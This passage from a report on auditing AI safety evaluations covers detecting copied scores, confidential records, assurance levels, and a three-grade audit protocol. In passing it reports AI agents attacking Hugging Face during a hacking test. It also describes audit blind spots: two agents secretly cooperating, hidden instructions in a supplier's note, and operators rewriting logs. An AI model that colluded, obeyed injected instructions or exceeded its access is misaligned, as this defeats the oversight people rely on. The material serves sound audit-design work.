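A statement of coverage can be false, so an auditor should check it against another source where possible. The Hugging Face investigators used a random sample of messages, which tested coverage better than any signature on the transcripts would have.

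Coverage also includes unreported runs. Suppose chance typically moves Model A's score by 3 percentage points from one run to the next. If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes only the lowest score, that score will on average be nearly 5 points too low, even though every record of the published run could be genuine. To prevent this, an auditor could require the developer to log each run when it starts, so that the nine missing results would be obvious. This works only if the developer can't run the model outside the logging system.

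### Signs of undisclosed copying

Neither STREAM nor Evaluation Cards includes a test for concealed copying. Every Eval Ever's software warns contributors about duplicate records, but someone could avoid the warning by changing a few details, so an auditor has to look for other signs of copying.

Identical mistakes can reveal that a result was copied. Babbage and Sang could recognise a copied logarithm by its wrong last digit. Copying is harder to detect this way in AI results, because two honest runs of the same model will fail many of the same tasks. A fault specific to one run is a better sign.

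Batzner and colleagues found such a fault when they reran 14 tests on three models and compared the results with the official records of HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. On one reasoning test, the official record for a model called Pythia contained empty answers, which all scored zero. In the rerun, the model gave real answers and got a few right. If another laboratory claimed to have run the test independently but also had only empty answers, an auditor should suspect copying. The laboratory might have an innocent explanation, such as the same fault in the software that ran the model.

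**Equal scores.** Suppose two laboratories each give Model A the 200 tasks. It always passes 35 of them, always fails 115 and has an even chance on each of the other 50. The two scores will be equal about 8% of the time. If one such report in 100 is a copy, finding equal scores raises the probability of copying only to about 11%. Equal scores on five separate tests of this kind are much stronger evidence of copying, because they would occur by chance only about once in 300,000 cases.

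These figures assume that the model's answers vary between runs. An evaluator can remove most of the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, and honest reruns may then match closely. The auditor needs to know the temperature before treating a match as suspicious, but most public records omit it.

**Overlapping items.** Every Eval Ever can store a digest of each question together with its reference answer, so an auditor can find identical items in tests with different names. An auditor can also use the digests to detect when two tests with the same name contain different items. In another of the reruns, Batzner and colleagues followed HELM's recipe but got an entirely different set of examples, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. Digests miss even slightly reworded questions, so the auditor should also search for shared phrases.

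The publisher of a test can put a long random string, often called a canary, in the test's files. A model that can complete the string has probably trained on a copy of those files. The reporting framework by Reuel and colleagues includes an item for such strings. A canary can show that a model may have trained on the questions, but not that a laboratory copied a result, and anyone can delete it from a copy of the files.

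Publishers could adapt the idea to catch copied results by giving each laboratory a version of the test with a few harmless differences in wording. If one laboratory's transcripts contained wording given only to another, the auditor would know that somebody had shared them. This would work only while the laboratories kept their versions private.

Of these methods, comparing items and planting marker strings are established ways to find test questions in training data, and looking for shared errors is established in other fields. Using any of them to detect copied AI results is still more of a proposal, and the error rates are unknown. An auditor who finds a match should therefore request the raw records instead of making an accusation.

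### Records too dangerous to publish

An auditor may need to see questions and answers that would help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer omit them from the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute. The third party then provides a statement for the report about what it received. A developer that does this loses no points under STREAM.

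For a biology test, the confidential file could contain the full tasks, the names of the pathogens, the model's successful answers and the detailed marking instructions. The developer can usually still publish the number and type of tasks, the grader's qualifications, the model version, the safeguards, the dates and the number of runs. Under the STREAM standard, the developer should also publish a sample question and answer. An example in the standard hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows the kind of protocol requested and places the question at the 54th percentile of difficulty.

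The third party should state which records it examined and what it checked, because its statement is only as useful as the work behind it. "We received the file" adds almost nothing, while "we read all 140 failed attempts and agreed with the grader on 90" would have exposed the fault in Model A's evaluation.

A developer can also publish the digest of a confidential file. A second auditor could then confirm, years later, that it had received the same file as the first, without the public learning anything about the questions. If the file is short enough for someone to guess its contents and check each guess against the digest, the developer should add random characters to the file before computing the digest.

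Developers also withhold records for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence about its research, and STREAM doesn't require companies to publish proprietary methods. But these reasons rarely apply to the list of earlier results and tests behind a score. A developer can disclose that Model B's biology result came from Model A, or that 45 of a test's 100 questions came from older benchmarks, without revealing a dangerous protocol or a trade secret.

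## How much credit should a reused result receive?

A regulator that has traced every score back to its source still has to decide how much credit each one should receive. It could count only new tests that the assessor designed and ran. It could accept earlier results, as long as someone did the work well. Or it could give partial credit and publish how much it gave.

### Counting only fresh work

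On the strict view, an assessor gets credit only for tests it controls. The closest published support is in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which sets three necessary conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods and publish their findings without undue influence, to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. When the outside laboratory reran Model A's tasks, it was running tests that somebody else had designed, which the paper calls "execution without design".

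Writing a test doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either. Among the African projects and government institutes in the paper, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers, data, funding and model access behind it had at most partial independence. Free computing credits count as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) accepts that some AI developers' self-evaluations are sophisticated and transparent, but argues that these developers still can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as they can't audit their own accounts.

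Neither paper claims that a reused result deserves no credit, so the full strict position is a reconstruction. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* even assesses the independence of two projects that ran no models: a critique of a medical benchmark and a review of other studies.

The best reason to go further than these papers is probably that developers can exploit partial credit. If a regulator gives some credit for a citation and a little more for a rerun, a developer can collect many cheap documents instead of paying for one new test. Giving reused work no credit removes that incentive, and a regulator can apply this rule by asking who wrote the tasks and the grader.

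However, the rule also discards evidence. In the earlier example, a matching rerun lowered the chance that the score was wrong from 20% to about 11%. Under the strict rule, a developer whose score matched on a rerun would get no more credit than one whose score nobody had checked.

### Accepting sound earlier work

Medicines regulators and product certifiers already rely on other people's results. The case for doing the same with AI safety evaluations is also pieced together from arguments about cost, scarce staff and the dangers of testing.

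Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that test frontier AI probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. They also estimated, very roughly, that a basic outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, separate audits of the seven Claude models that Anthropic documented between April and September would have cost $2.1 million to $4.2 million. A large developer can afford this, so the shortage of staff is a better argument than cost for relying on existing results. An evaluator who spends a month repeating a biology test that was already done well can't spend that month on a risk that nobody has tested.

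Live tests can also do harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, and repeating such tests exposes outsiders to the same kind of risk. Dangerous biology questions are more likely to leak when more laboratories hold them.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) describes how reliance could work. An organisation submits its results with an evidence package that includes the original scores, the settings and checks for whether the model had seen the questions in training. An independent evaluator reviews the submission against a checklist. Another evaluator reruns 2% of all submissions, covering every organisation at least once per cycle and giving extra attention to scores near a cutoff that would rule a system out. If a rerun differs from the original by more than the reported confidence interval, somebody has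 to resolve the difference.

This takes much less work than repeating everything, but 2% is a small sample. If 20 organisations made 500 submissions, the evaluators would rerun ten of them, too few to cover every organisation. The reruns also use the original test materials, so they would probably confirm a score from a faulty grader. The reviewer with the checklist would have a better chance of finding that fault.

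### Giving partial credit

Ghanem and Al-Bander support the graded answer most clearly, arguing that auditors should grade their independence instead of declaring it. Brundage and colleagues also propose grades, but theirs mainly describe how thorough an audit is and how hard it would be to deceive the auditor.

Published ratings of AI companies already include partial credit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 10% for third-party replication of its safeguard tests. The developer used outside experts in some of its testing, but only to supplement its own teams, and gave no details of their methods or expertise. The answer to a yes-or-no question about outside testing would have left out most of these details.

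### What each AI Assurance Level takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At each level, the auditor takes less on trust from the company.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, with some non-public information | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
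| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months on documents, interviews and tests, and repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and decisions | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
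| AAL-4, very high | Add hardware checks, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | That nobody has an unknown way around the checks or the cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, auditors could carry out only AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible in 2027 with large investments.

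A review of the developer's published scores would not reach even AAL-1, because auditors at that level run their own private tests. At AAL-2 they also rerun some of the developer's tests to check that the developer ran them as described. Such a rerun could expose invented scores or selective reporting, but it might repeat a grader's mistake. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at every level to check that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, which would help. But they explicitly call for several teams with "no shared dependencies" only at AAL-4, so two audits at a lower level could miss the same problem.

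An audit's conclusions expire when the conditions behind them change. Each certificate would list those conditions, such as the model version, its safeguards and how customers access it, and define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody had reviewed it. The auditor could also set a fixed expiry date for the certificate.

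Suppose an auditor certifies a model that has no web access, and the developer later connects it to a search engine. The certificate would no longer fully apply, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. A customer with an old copy of the report wouldn't know this, so Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that shows each company's current audit conclusions.

Deciding which changes matter is difficult. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should trigger a new review. Software that checks a model's "fingerprint" through its public interface can show that something has changed without relying on the company to report it, but somebody still has to judge whether the change affects safety.

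### Three grades for one audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, first published in September 2026, covers audits of AI agents, including those done by other AI agents. It gives each audit three grades, each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence without detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system itself |
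| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the same model version | The operator or provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody after logging, though the provider could invent a record beforehand |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI components, and the auditor gets the data by a separate route | Only somebody who defeats the hardware's protection |

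The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor uses the same AI model as the audited system (0) and relies on that system's own account of what it did (0), the overall grade is 0, whereas the average would be 1.

If either side doesn't disclose its components, the grade for sharing can't be higher than 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander summarise this rule as "unknown is not independent". The disclosure has to cover what was actually running, which a package's name and version may not show. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a safety filter that had silently failed to load most of its rules.

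Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what share of the faults missed by an AI agent different audits would find. In their example, the agent checks a company's invoices. An internal team, graded (1, 0, 1), audits it using ordinary logs and a second agent from the same model family. In two of the four fault categories, hidden instructions in a supplier's note and duplicate invoices with altered payment details, the team would find and report 5.9% of the missed faults. It would find none in the other two, where an operator rewrites the logs or the two agents secretly cooperate. An outside firm that uses different tools and has records from attested hardware, graded (2, 3, 3), would find and report at least 77.3% in every category.

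These rates come from assumed parameters, not from measurements of real audits. For the internal team, Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses had a common cause with the first agent's. This gives the second agent a 9.9% chance of catching a fault the first one missed. They also assumed the team would report 60% of what it caught, so the chance that it catches and reports such a fault is 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%). Other values they considered give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. They advise against quoting the figures as expected detection rates for any real system.

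### Is an audit only as good as its weakest part?

The argument for using the lowest grade is that somebody who wants an undeserved good report can attack any part of the audit. A dishonest auditor can sign a report whatever the quality of the evidence, and forged evidence can mislead an honest auditor. Strength in one part therefore doesn't compensate for weakness in another.

This is convincing for fraud, but Model A's faulty grader was an honest mistake, not an attempt to exploit the weakest part of an audit. If nobody tampered with the developer's ordinary logs, the weakness behind the low evidence grade did no harm, and the minimum rule made the audit look worse than it was. A regulator usually can't know this in advance, so caution is reasonable when the stakes are high, but being cautious is different from accurately estimating how much evidence there is.

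Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on all 64 possible sets of grades in their own model. For each set, they put the overall grade and the detection rate in the worst category of fault on the same scale, then compared the two.

| Way of combining the grades | Gives too much credit | Gives too little credit | Rank correlation with worst-case detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | 26.6% of sets | 23.4% | 0.69 |
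| Average | 92.2% | 4.7% | 0.68 |
| Product | 15.6% | 34.4% | 0.71 |

Taking the lowest of the three grades is much more cautious than averaging them, but barely better at ordering audits correctly. Multiplying the grades is slightly more cautious still and orders audits slightly better, but it more often gives too little credit. This comparison also depends on assuming that self-review never leads to a reported fault. If it did so 20% of the time, averaging would order audits better than taking the lowest grade.

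Audits with the same overall grade can also differ widely in how many faults they find. In the model, an internal team with different tools and records from attested hardware (1, 3, 3) would find at least 51.6% of faults in every category. A regulator's auditor who relied on ordinary logs (3, 3, 1) would find none in two of the four categories. Both audits have an overall grade of 1. The internal team also does better than an audit graded (2, 2, 2), which finds 45.8% in its worst categories.

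The rule also compares grades that have no common unit, so a 2 for who controls the auditor may not be worth as much as a 2 for evidence. If the scale had split one level into two, some audits would have received a different overall grade for the same work.

Ghanem and Al-Bander accept most of these objections. They keep the rule because it is easy to read and points to the weakest part of the audit, but they require the auditor to publish all three grades. This is the right compromise because a regulator could use the lowest grade as a warning and the three separate grades to decide what further work to ask for.

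### Grading the four documents about Model A

Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for shared components compares an auditor with the system it audits. For the documents about Model A, it is more useful to compare each document's evidence with the developer's original test, counting the tasks, harness and grader as the components. This adapts their protocol, so the results are only illustrative.

We assume that the developer pays the outside laboratory and the auditor, that the index publisher takes no money from the developer, and that all the records are unsigned files.

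1. In Model B's system card, the developer reviews its own work (0), reuses every component (0) and offers only its own account of the result (0). The grades are (0, 0, 0).
2. The index publisher is a separate organisation, but nobody appointed it and it has no right of access. The protocol has no grade for this, and 2 is the closest. The publisher copied the score (0) from the developer's published account (0), so the grades are (2, 0, 0).
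3. The laboratory that reran the test is a separate organisation paid by the developer (2). It used the same tasks, harness and grader (0), and it has ordinary logs of its own run (1). The grades are (2, 0, 1).
4. The auditor is also a separate organisation paid by the developer (2). The auditor counted the passes without help from the developer's software, but accepted the grader's decision on every attempt (0). The evidence is the developer's ordinary logs (1), so the grades are again (2, 0, 1).

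All four documents therefore have an overall grade of 0. Extra work could raise each of them.

| Document | Work that would raise it to 1 | Work that would raise it to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model B's system card | A second internal team tests Model B with a new grader and keeps the logs | An outside firm tests Model B with its own tasks, harness and grader, and signs its records in a witnessed log |
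| Safety index | The publisher obtains the transcripts and regrades them | The publisher runs its own test of Model A, with new components and signed, witnessed records |
| Outside rerun | The laboratory regrades its transcripts with its own grader | The laboratory also writes new tasks, builds its own harness and reruns the test with signed, witnessed records |
| Auditor's report | The auditor reads the transcripts and regrades them by hand | The auditor arranges a new test with new components and signed, witnessed records |

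For documents 2 to 4, the easiest improvement is to regrade the transcripts. This would have shown that Model A succeeded at 110 tasks instead of 60. Regrading wouldn't have helped if the problem had been in the tasks rather than the grading.

An auditor can't raise the evidence grade of a developer's old files by signing them, because the developer could have changed them beforehand. A higher grade requires a new run, unless the developer signed and logged the records at the time of the original evaluation.

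Reaching 3 would require a regulator or another third party to appoint and pay the assessor, and to give it access that the developer couldn't refuse. The new test would also have to share nothing with the old one and run on attested hardware. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that auditors appointed this way barely exist.

A document with an overall grade of 0 can still contain evidence. The rerun and the index both have that grade, but only the rerun could have exposed an invented score. The rerun and the auditor's report even have the same three grades, although the auditor would not have noticed records that the developer had made up. To know what a document adds, a regulator still has to ask which errors it could have exposed.

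Under the rule on undisclosed components, a laboratory can also get a higher grade by disclosing less. This laboratory gets a 0 for sharing because it admits that it reused everything. If it hadn't disclosed the grader, the rule would only have capped its sharing grade at 1, and a generous assessor could have given it a 1. It could then have met the minimum of (1, 1, 1) that Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest for low-risk systems, which it now fails. Giving undisclosed components a 0 would remove this advantage.

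### Will grades become boxes to tick?

Once a grade becomes a target, companies and auditors may look for the easiest way to reach it. A laboratory could switch to another company's AI grader and sign all its logs, but still ask the same poor questions. Its grades would go up, but it would have learned nothing new about whether the model was dangerous. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a high grade on a badly designed audit is only "well-attested irrelevance".

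A law can fail in a similar way. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change how employers behave. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest adding to the law minimum grades for shared components and evidence, which could make the audits more trustworthy but wouldn't widen what they cover.

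Brundage and colleagues also worry about box-ticking and the opposite danger, that vague standards would let companies shop for a favourable opinion. They propose a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB in financial auditing, to inspect the auditors under government-approved standards. One way to inspect an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. This check would be harder to satisfy with paperwork, although two auditors could still make the same mistake.

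The objection is a good reason not to treat a high grade as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to abandon grades. The alternative in many rules is a single box marked "independent", which is even easier to tick. If the laboratory had been required to state on a form whose grader it used, a regulator would at least have known where to look for the fault in Model A's evaluation.

### Do paid auditors compete on leniency?

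Some proposals would have the government license private verification organisations and let developers choose among them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model, argues that it could keep technical findings separate from politics. California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of this general kind.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that such organisations would do only the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant agency if they didn't like a rating. The agencies had government approval too, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival.

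A developer can get an unsafe model passed by shopping around for auditors, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that tries them one after another until one passes the model will succeed 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If the developer must publish each auditor's name when the work begins and the result when it ends, readers will see the failed audits as well as the pass.

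Supporters of private auditing can reply that a bad auditor will lose its reputation or licence. Scholl acknowledges that Arthur Andersen lost its clients after Enron collapsed. But he points out that FTX's accountants were fined only $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few exist. AI has even fewer specialised auditors, so a regulator might be just as reluctant to close one.

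Scholl also doubts that customers will insist on strict auditors. The buyer of a building wants it to meet the fire code because the buyer would suffer in a fire. But some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient auditor, because other people would bear much of any harm.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations depend heavily on this dispute. They assume that an outside firm paid by the audited company reports 90% of the faults it finds and an internal team reports 60%. If competition for clients lowered the outside firm's rate to 30%, its worst-case result would fall from 77.3% to about 26%, half that of an internal team with equally good tools and evidence.

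Limiting how much an auditor earns from one client would help but would be difficult in a small industry. Other professions use thresholds of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor whose income came equally from six AI developers would get about 17% from each.

Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors who depend on the companies they audit may rubber-stamp those companies' claims. At AAL-3, they require someone other than the company to fund the audit. Their requirements are lighter at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the levels that are most practical now, so the company can still pay for those audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes his organisation as a think tank that promotes frontier AI auditing and plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the main auditor. It therefore has an interest in the field's growth, though a smaller one than a firm that sells audits.

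Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This could work well for ordinary business losses. Brundage and colleagues doubt that insurance will be as useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, which tests for biological weapons and loss of control are meant to address.

A regulator could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign auditors at random. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. But the regulator could still have auditors compete on accuracy, rather than on pleasing developers, by giving more work to those whose findings held up when somebody repeated their audits. Nobody has tried this for frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues found little evidence from other fields about which way of paying auditors works best.

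Changing who pays would not be enough if developers could still decide which evaluators get access. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms whether it pays evaluators or only invites them. A regulator that assigned auditors would therefore also need legal power to make developers give them access.
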